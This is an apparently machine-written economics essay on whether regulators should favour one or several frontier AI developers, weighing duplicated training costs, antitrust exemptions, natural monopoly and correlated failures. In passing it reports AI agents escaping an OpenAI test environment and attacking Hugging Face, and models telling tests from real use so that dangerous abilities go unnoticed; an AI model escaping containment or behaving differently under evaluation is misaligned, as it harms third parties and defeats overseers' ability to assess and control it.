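# One Frontier AI Developer or Several: Duplicated Training Costs, Comparison and Correlated Failures

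## The regulator's choice and what she cannot see

A frontier AI developer is a company or public project that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These are general-purpose models, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines by their ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing computer code, answering scientific questions or producing images. The developer trains a model using very large amounts of data and computing power, then refines it for particular uses, tests it for dangerous abilities and sells access to it. Several companies do this at the same time, and each pays for much of the same work.

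Having more than one frontier developer duplicates training costs, which looks wasteful. In water supply and electricity transmission, such duplication is the standard reason for having a single supplier under public supervision. But a second developer may succeed where the first fails, and outsiders can compare the two developers' results. Having a second developer may also make both hurry. Whether the regulator should want one frontier developer or several depends on the size of these effects, which she has to judge without seeing the developers' true costs, the full abilities of their models or the effort they put into safety. "The regulator" here means any public authority whose decisions affect how many frontier developers there are, whether a competition agency, a licensing body or a ministry with money to spend.

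### Who is at the frontier

Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in between. First place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, changes hands often. Fable 5.2 took it that month with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

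The number of frontier developers depends on where one draws the line. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, describes a race between two companies with equal model scores, which is hard to reconcile with Google's model being the one Fable 5.2 had to pass. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from four companies in 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. But a count of releases is a poor guide to the frontier, since it includes small, cheap models such as Meta's Muse Ember. A fair reading of late 2026 is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly at the front, with Meta, Alibaba and Elon Musk's xAI among those behind them.

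The number of companies may also overstate the number of independent interests. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary, points out that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

### The levers

No public authority appears to set the number of frontier developers directly. The American measures now in force or on their way concern conduct, and one company or twenty could comply with them. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Federal bills that would go further have not become law. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, several large companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a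 supervising board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Other powers do affect the number of developers, usually as a side effect. A competition authority can use merger control to stop one developer from buying another, which can keep the number from falling but cannot create a new developer. In the United States, federal agencies and state attorneys general can both sue to block a deal, and National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* describes several recent national cases in which states publicly broke with the federal enforcers. The European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in twenty years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

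The regulator's power to block mergers is also weakest in a crash. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the one the railroads went through could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A rival that has run out of money will leave the market whether or not the regulator blocks its sale, and American merger law already recognises a "failing firm" defence for such purchases. If she wants several developers to remain after a bust, she has to think about it beforehand.

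Licensing would go further, since nobody could release (or perhaps even train) a frontier model without official approval. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for something close to this in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his proposal included mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, Fortune (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the idea to established drug companies designing an approval process for generic drugs so costly that no generic ever reaches the market.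 The worry is reasonable because much of the cost of passing a test is the same for small and large developers, so a demanding test can reduce the number of developers even if it sets no limit on them. A licensing body could also set the number of companies directly, as governments do when they auction a fixed number of mobile-phone licences, but Amodei proposed a test for models and no quota of companies.

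Public money can increase the number of frontier developers. A government can use grants, cheap computing power or large contracts to support a developer that private investors would not, or it can train a frontier model itself. A public laboratory that works alongside the companies adds a developer, but a national programme that absorbs them leaves only one, with the concentration of power that critics of such a programme fear.

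### The dispute over antitrust exemptions

An antitrust exemption keeps companies separate but lets them cooperate on a matter where the law would otherwise expect them to compete. In the autumn of 2026, that matter was how fast they improved their AI models. In July, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the details. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside every company, then common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. He conceded that some of the coordination between companies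 was "legally challenging" and would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

The legal problem is the Sherman Act, the 1890 American law against agreements in restraint of trade. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks very much like a promise to produce less. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, thinks the companies hurt their own case by what they said, because competition economists first ask whether an agreement cuts output and care little about the motive. He thinks the companies should have presented joint safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's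 antitrust division, disagrees in the same article, arguing that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe raises output in the end and that the law already protects it.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance does not necessarily cover the pace of development, model capabilities or the timing of releases, which are what the companies wanted to discuss.

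Officials were sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Two Biden-era enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for special treatment, and Kanter argued that the law does not prohibit genuine safety work. The companies disagreed among themselves. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company was already talking to Anthropic and Google about safety and needed no waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies. By 7 October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had approached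 Congress and the agencies about a broad exemption, which went well beyond Amodei's public request. A new lawsuit had also been filed by then over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust specialists. Their most common answer, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was that no exemption is necessary and that guidance from the agencies would help. One objected even to agencies weighing safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1978 to accept public safety as a defence for a ban on competitive bidding. The report names no respondents and gives no tally, so it is weak evidence of what the profession thinks,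 but the answers match what current and former officials said publicly.

Such a waiver would not change the number of developers. Three or more companies would still compete over price and customers, but they would decide on pace together. Ferguson suspects that competition would suffer more broadly, because new regulation would keep entrants out while the waiver spared the incumbents from competing with each other. Cooperation over safety can also reduce safety, as when European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic.

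Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A legal speed limit would bind each company separately, so the companies would have much less need to agree on one among themselves.

### Hidden information and hidden action

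Whichever policy tool she uses, the regulator has to judge companies that know more about themselves than she does. Economists divide what she cannot see into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is what a firm knows about its own circumstances and she does not, such as the actual cost of a training run or what a model can do. Hidden action is what a firm does that she cannot observe, above all how much money, staff and time it devotes to safety.

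A developer's engineers know, for example, how much of its research it has handed over to AI, but a regulator who must decide whether the industry is moving too fast does not. Fist, Khan and colleagues observe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about this stays inside the companies, and that no disclosure requirement covers the vast majority of it. If the regulator asks a company, she should expect an answer that suits it. A company that hopes for a subsidy, for instance, has a reason to overstate its costs.

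Information can be hidden from the regulator only if someone else knows it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In that case the developer may know no more than the regulator, and a reporting duty cannot make a company disclose what it has not found out.

Hidden action is a problem when a developer promises to test every model thoroughly before release. The regulator cannot easily tell whether the staff spent three months on the tests or rushed through them in a week. A year without accidents does not settle the question, because a careless company may have been lucky. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to address this problem by working inside AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to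 pace AI development* quotes him as saying they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators.

### The accounting

The regulator's question then comes down to a sum, which she can work out for a second developer, a third or a tenth:

*value of one more developer = redundancy + what comparison reveals − duplicated cost − added shared hazard*

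Redundancy is the gain from having another developer that may succeed, or keep operating, when the first fails. The gain from comparison is the improvement in the regulator's decisions when she can compare one developer's costs, test results or safety record with another's. Duplicated cost is the additional developer's spending that would be unnecessary if one developer served the same users. Added shared hazard is the increase in the risk of a disaster that harms everyone, whichever developer causes it. This risk may rise, for example, because rivals cut their tests short to release first.

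These terms are gains and losses to the public, so a developer that makes no profit for its shareholders can still be worth having. Nobody can yet put a reliable dollar figure on all four terms, so the sum is mainly a way to keep track of the argument. The hazard term could even have the opposite sign. Amodei believes commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom, but also that a company with good safety practices can shame or tempt others into copying them. If the second effect were stronger, another developer would lower the shared hazard. The waiver he asked for in September was meant to reduce that hazard without closing any company.

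Redundancy needs one more idea, because a spare is worth little if it breaks whenever the original does. Imagine two fair coins, one for each developer, with heads for success and tails for failure. If the coins have nothing to do with each other, both land tails one time in four. Now let the second coin sometimes copy the first. With probability ρ (the Greek letter rho) it shows whatever the first coin showed, and the rest of the time it falls freely. The first coin lands tails half the time; when it does, the second is also tails either because it copied, with probability ρ, or because it fell that way by itself, with probability (1 − ρ)/2. So

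*chance that both fail = ½ × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/4*

The failure correlation, ρ, measures how strongly one developer's failure goes with another's, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If each of two developers has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25 percent when ρ is 0, 37.5 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 50 percent when ρ is 1. That last figure is the same as the risk with a single developer, so paying for a second does not reduce it.

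Each coin lands tails half the time, whatever the value of ρ. A regulator who examines developers one at a time could therefore learn how often each of them fails and still not know how often they fail together. Developers might "copy" each other because they train on the same data, use the same methods or rely on the same contractor. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Coins that copy each other would produce a cluster like that, but so would independent coins that each land tails too often.

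## What a second training programme costs

Duplicated cost has more published figures than any other factor the regulator weighs. But those figures measure what developers spend, and much of what a second developer spends is not duplication. If two companies with a hundred million users each merged, the new company would still have two hundred million users to serve. It could save only on work that does not grow with the number of users, which is mostly creating the model.

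### Where the money goes

The final training run produces the model that the developer releases to the public. Before that run, the developer does small trial runs, tests new methods, trains models it never releases, and produces synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models. It also pays researchers and buys or collects data. After release, it pays for inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests.

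Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to the final runs of its released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figure rests on press reports of its total computing bill and on estimates of what each released model cost to train, made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The Chinese figures depend on guesses about how efficiently the chips ran and what an hour on them cost. For one MiniMax video model, plausible estimates range from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, the errors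 would have to be very large for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three companies.

A wider breakdown by Epoch AI covers all operating expenses:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
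| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Epoch took the Anthropic column from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025 and calls it somewhat speculative, but it fits what Anthropic has published since. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. If Epoch's total is right, that leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, compared with about $2 billion in the third.

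The newest company accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, after allowing for free users, at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Anthropic does not say how it divides its computing between training and research, so the cost of its final training runs is unknown.

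Spending has climbed since then. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, according to Sacra, more than for the whole first half. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion in that quarter and that the company returned to an operating loss. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These totals are a poor guide to duplicated cost because they include computing that will serve customers.

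### What a merger would save

If two developers merge and train one model instead of two, they save the cost of one final training run. They could save much of that money without merging by sharing a base model and refining it separately. A merger also avoids repeating experiments that both developers would have run. If each company spends $50 million to discover that the same idea does not work, the second $50 million is duplication. If they test different ideas, a merger that cancels one of the experiments also loses its findings. Developers keep their failed experiments secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two research programmes overlap.

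Two companies duplicate work on data when they each collect and clean the same public web pages, but not when they pay experts to write different sets of problems.

Part of the staff bill is not a cost to the public. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that people who can build frontier models take years to train, so a new developer usually has to hire them from the leaders at a premium. If a merger ended this bidding for staff, the company would pay its researchers less, but no labour or material would be freed for other uses.

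Sales costs are also large. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent about 19 percent of its revenue, or some $3.1 billion, on partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026, more than it spent on serving customers. A single developer would not need to win customers from a rival, but it would still have to pay the cloud companies that resell its models.

Serving costs would mostly remain after a merger. The merged company might save a little by using one pool of chips to cover both companies' busy hours. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices in the third quarter, according to Sacra, and a larger pool might have let it buy less.

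### One firm's cost against two

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. The exact condition is that costs are *subadditive*. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, write it like this, where *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity:

*C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂*

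In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost *F* to create its model and then *c* for each unit it serves. One firm spends *F + cQ* to serve *Q* units, while two spend *2F + cQ* between them. The difference is *F*, however the two divide the customers. With this cost function, any fixed cost, even one dollar, makes the industry a natural monopoly. The regulator therefore needs to know how large *F* is relative to everything else.

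If each firm has a fixed cost of 5 and serving everyone costs 20, one firm spends 25 and two firms spend 30 between them, which is 20 percent more. If serving everyone costs 95, one firm spends 100 and two spend 105, which is 5 percent more. The waste is 5 in both cases, but it adds much less to the cost of each answer in the larger market.

A rough version of the same calculation is possible with Anthropic's accounts. Two developers, each with Anthropic's computing costs from the first half of 2026, would together spend $17.9 billion, not counting staff and marketing. If a merger saved all of one company's computing for training, research and internal use, the two separate companies would cost about 50 percent more than the merged one. If it saved only one company's final training runs, and these took a tenth of research computing as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the difference would be about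 3 percent. Nearly all of that range comes from not knowing how many of the two companies' experiments are the same.

The assumption that each additional unit costs the same can also fail. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once it reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first could, which would end the natural monopoly. The example fits a trained model poorly because a developer can copy the model onto as many chips as it can get. Chips and electricity do run short, but one company serving everyone would need about as much of both as two companies serving half each.

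### Why too many firms may enter

If having several firms wastes money, the market may not correct it. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed why in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). A firm deciding whether to enter a market counts all the profit it will make, including profit from customers who would otherwise have bought much the same thing from a rival, but ignores the rival's loss. Economists call this business stealing, and it can make entry profitable for the firm even when it is wasteful overall.

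Their linear case gives exact numbers. Identical firms each pay a fixed cost *K* to enter. They then compete on quantity: each decides how much to produce, given what the others produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take it all. The price falls in a straight line as total output *Q* rises, *P = a − bQ*, and each unit costs *c* to make. Write *S* for *(a − c)²/b*, which measures the size of the market. With *n* firms, each earns *S/(n + 1)²* before it pays the fixed cost, so firms go on entering until

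*S/(n + 1)² = K*

The total gain to buyers and firms, after fixed costs, is *(S/2)[1 − 1/(n + 1)²] − nK*. It is largest at the number of firms *n\** for which

*S/(n\* + 1)³ = K*

Both left-hand sides equal *K*, which gives

*(n\* + 1)³ = (n + 1)²*

If 7 firms enter, the right side is 8² = 64. Since 4³ is also 64, the best number is 3.

For example, let *K* be 1 and *S* be 64. A fourth firm enters because it earns 2.56 and pays only 1 to enter. Buyers gain 2.48 from lower prices, but the three existing firms lose 4.32 in total. Including the entrant's 2.56, the public gains only 0.72 before the fixed cost, which is less than the 1 that the entrant spends.

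The total gain is 27 with three firms, 24.5 with seven firms that duplicate everything, and 23 with one unregulated firm. The single firm does worst because it charges so much that many people who would pay more than the cost go without. The only arrangement that beats three firms is a single firm required to sell at cost, with its fixed cost paid some other way. That gives a gain of 31, but the regulator would have to know the cost.

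Mankiw and Whinston's linear case assumes that every firm makes the same product at the same known cost, so extra firms cannot teach the regulator anything. It also leaves out accidents that harm outsiders, and product variety. Mankiw and Whinston showed that variety can reverse the result, because an entrant with a distinct product keeps only part of the benefit it brings. Goldstein and Salib think that AI models are distinct enough for this to matter. For example, some users find Claude's manner less annoying than ChatGPT's and may be willing to pay for both. Mankiw and Whinston's model also assumes that every firm has the same fixed cost, whereas a frontier developer chooses how large a training run to pay for.

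### The dispute over natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra argue that frontier AI will become concentrated. A developer pays a large fixed cost for the main training run, a smaller one to adapt the model to each use, and little for each answer. The same model can write code, plan holidays and check documents, so one company can spread its fixed cost over many industries. Spending on computing for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year over the previous 15 years. As the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra suggest that this helps explain why three start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, effectively gave up their independence in 2024, when larger companies hired their leading staff and licensed their technology.

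Some argue that AI development also favours the leading company in a way that water supply and railways do not. If a developer's models help with its research, the company with the best model would also improve fastest, and its lead might grow until nobody could catch it.

But when Korinek and Vipra wrote in autumn 2024, they did not think this had happened. They described competition as fierce and prices as barely above the cost of running the models. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They also left open whether the fixed cost or the market would grow faster, which their forecast depends on.

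Goldstein and Salib argue that the fixed cost of training is already small relative to the market. They cite a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion a year for inference, and the $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. On those numbers, several companies could afford to train a frontier model. User data also matters less than it used to, though some scholars expected it to lock in the leader as it did in social media. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Well-designed problems matter more for this than having a billion users.

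The comparison with serving costs is the weak point, because the billion-dollar estimate covers one training run and leaves out the experiments needed to produce it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than twice as much on training, research and internal use, including such experiments, as on serving customers. Goldstein and Salib treat heavy research spending as investment in growth. That is fair for a company that could stop spending, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to spend the money again for the next model.

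Their comparison with revenue has held up better. Training, research and internal use cost Anthropic slightly more than its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only about 36 percent of revenue a year later. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368 percent on the year before, while computing and infrastructure costs were up 300 percent. At least at this company, the market was outgrowing the fixed cost, which supports the view that there is room for several developers. In the third quarter, however, the ratio of revenue to the computing bill fell from 2.08 to 1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on its expensive short-term computing. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and one fast-growing company's accounts may not be a good guide to its rivals' finances.

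### How quickly followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that soon after the leader releases a model, another company can build one almost as good for much less money. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek released V3, a better model, in late 2024 and reported a training cost of just over $5 million.

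Critics objected that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price. Their answer is reasonable for a company content to match V3, but a regulator can't use it to estimate the cost of continuing to follow the leading developer, since the follower will need new research for the next model.

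They cite a general trend in which the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower pays 59 percent of what the leader paid after six months, and 35 percent after a year. Meanwhile, the leader has moved on to a more expensive run. If frontier spending triples each year, as Korinek and Vipra report, a follower six months behind pays about a third of the leader's current bill, and one a year behind pays about a ninth. These are rough estimates from two trends that may not last. On the same assumptions, a follower that wants to stay six months behind has to triple its own spending every year, which supports Korinek and Vipra's argument.

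Small companies do follow the leader on small budgets. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, according to Denain and Wu. They also looked for evidence that followers save money by learning from the leader which methods work. Such companies should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the others', when its video models are excluded. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the data can't settle whether followers save money this way.

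Open models, which anyone can download and run, are another test of Goldstein and Salib's view that no developer can charge monopoly prices for the same model for long. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a personal computer trailed the frontier by less than a year. This supports the view, because a leading developer that stopped improving its model would soon have to compete with free ones.

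It does not show that several companies can afford to be at the frontier, where Korinek and Vipra expect concentration. A follower may also depend on the leader. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. Distillation requires an original model that someone has paid to train, and a leader can make copying harder by restricting access. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. If developers start to keep their best models for their own research, the lead that Korinek and Vipra fear could grow without followers seeing it. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss that possibility.

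The two arguments concern different kinds of company. A cheap follower adds little duplicated cost, but if it works mainly by copying, it may not be much of a replacement for a leader that fails. A second company that does its own frontier research costs more. Goldstein and Salib say that the resulting innovation "certainly" outweighs the waste. They may be right, but they don't measure the innovation or the waste.

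### Whether one developer would save the money

A merger removes duplicated cost only if the merged company spends less than the two companies did. It might instead put both budgets into one larger training run, which would give the public a somewhat better model but no saving.

A merger would probably not reduce spending on computing at first. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, so it could easily find a use for any chips a merger freed. Much of the money is also already committed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and a merger would not by itself cancel them.

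Over a longer period, whether a single developer would spend less depends on why developers spend so much now. If they mainly fear falling behind each other, a single developer could cut its spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. A company without rivals would not have that worry. It would also gain less from a better model, since many of the buyers would already be its customers. But a merger of American developers would still face competition from Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fear of falling behind would remain.

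Rivalry does not always make training runs larger. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that a larger run would have taken more time, and that market pressure was probably why OpenAI did not wait. A single developer with no deadline might have chosen the larger run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

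If it did, the gain would be modest. Goldstein and Salib point out that a model's performance rises so slowly with computing that doubling it takes several orders of magnitude more. Combining two equal budgets would only double the computing, though it would also make a run of that size affordable sooner. The chips might do more good elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so there are many other users, and SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. To secure the saving, the regulator would have to limit what the single developer spends on research or charges its customers. To set a sensible limit, she would need to know how much a frontier model has to cost, and the only company that could tell her would benefit from giving a high figure.

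## Redundancy, and how far developers fail together

Some of a second developer's spending duplicates the first's, but it also provides insurance in case the first never produces a system that is both useful and safe, or has to withdraw one after release. This insurance is worth less if the second developer is likely to fail at the same time.

### Independent failures

Suppose that a usable, safe system is worth 100 to the public, that each developer fails to produce one with probability 0.3, and that each developer costs 10. A single developer succeeds 70 percent of the time, so it adds 70. A second developer makes a difference only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it adds 21. A third makes a difference only if the first two fail and it succeeds, so it adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 6.3, which is less than it costs. After costs,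 the public gains 60 from one developer, 71 from two and 67.3 from three, so two developers are best.

If *V* is the value of a working system and *q* the chance that a developer fails, then

*value added by developer number n = V(1 − q)qⁿ⁻¹*

The best number of developers grows slowly with the value of a working system. If that value rises from 100 to 1,000, the best number only doubles, from two to four, because a third developer adds 63, a fourth 18.9 and a fifth 5.7.

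If developers fail independently, a second one raises the chance that at least one succeeds by the most, 25 percentage points, when each has an even chance of failing. It adds only 9 points when each fails a tenth of the time, because the first rarely needs a replacement, or nine-tenths of the time, because the replacement rarely works. A regulator who thinks building a safe system is easy and one who thinks it nearly impossible could therefore both decide against paying for a second developer.

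Developers also differ in how well they succeed. The best of several firms is more likely to be good than a single firm is, which economists call the *sampling effect*. If each developer's system is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, independently of the others, the expected quality of the best system is 50 with one developer, 67 with two and 75 with three. The public gets the whole benefit only if everyone can use the best system, which is easier with software than with most products, as long as its developer can get enough chips.

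### Parallel research

The case for paying several teams to solve the same problem is older than the AI industry. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation study, Nelson (1959) argued that the US Air Force should run rival projects in the early, cheap stages of developing a weapon. He thought this made most sense when the technical advance sought was large, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

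Nelson published a fuller version in 1961, using a fighter aircraft as the example. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through that example. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two built in parallel, the chance that neither is good falls from 0.6 to 0.36. The expected cost falls to $88 million, including the second prototype, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes give the lowest expected total cost.

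Scherer objects that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could also build one, test it, and start another only if the first was poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, though the time rises to almost 66 months.

A regulator could do the same by relying on one developer and turning to a second only if the first fails. In the example with a prize of 100, she would then pay for the second developer only 30 percent of the time, which lowers its average cost from 10 to 3. Waiting is better as long as the delay destroys less than a third of the system's value. It is hard to say how long the delay would be in frontier AI. The quick rise of Musk's xAI is a poor guide because xAI could hire and learn from established rivals. A company that replaced a failed monopoly would have to hire largely from the monopoly, including people whose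 judgement had contributed to the failure.

Nelson argues for several projects, which need not mean several companies. American authorities supported five ways of producing material for the atomic bomb, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, centrifugal separation had been one of the two most promising methods in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. A programme that had put everything into centrifuges would have had to start again. One AI developer could also try several training methods, without paying for a second sales department. The reason to want separate companies is that one management may make the same mistake in all its projects, for example by misjudging which risks matter.

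However, separate companies do not always choose different methods. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows that rivals in a winner-takes-all race choose projects that are too similar. For example, suppose two firms use the standard method, which has a 0.7 probability of working for both and otherwise works for neither. If it works they share a prize of 100, so each expects 35. An unusual method works with probability 0.5, independently of the standard one. If one firm switches to it, the chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 0.7 to 0.85, which is worth 15 to the public. But the firm that switches now expects only 32.5, while its rival, which more often has the prize to itself, expects 52.5. Each firm would lose by switching, so both stay with the standard method.

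The result holds only if the unusual method costs more or is less likely to work. If it were as good as the standard one, firms would choose different methods anyway. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also studied a winner-take-all race and found that neither firms nor society had any preference for correlation as such.

Rivals that pursue similar research may still try more approaches between them than a single company would. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) shows, in a model of research portfolios, that a merger reduces both the duplication and the variety of research, while more intense competition increases variety.

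### Correlated failures

Now suppose that developers copy each other as the coins did. With probability ρ all of them share one outcome, and otherwise each succeeds or fails by itself. Each developer still fails 30 percent of the time. The chance that two fail together is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, and the second developer adds

*21(1 − ρ)*

| Failure correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | Second developer adds | After its cost of 10 |
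|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 15.75 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 5.25 | −4.75 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 | −10 |

The second developer covers its cost only if ρ is below about 0.52. Adding more developers cannot reduce the chance that all of them fail below 0.3ρ, which is 15 percent if ρ is 0.5.

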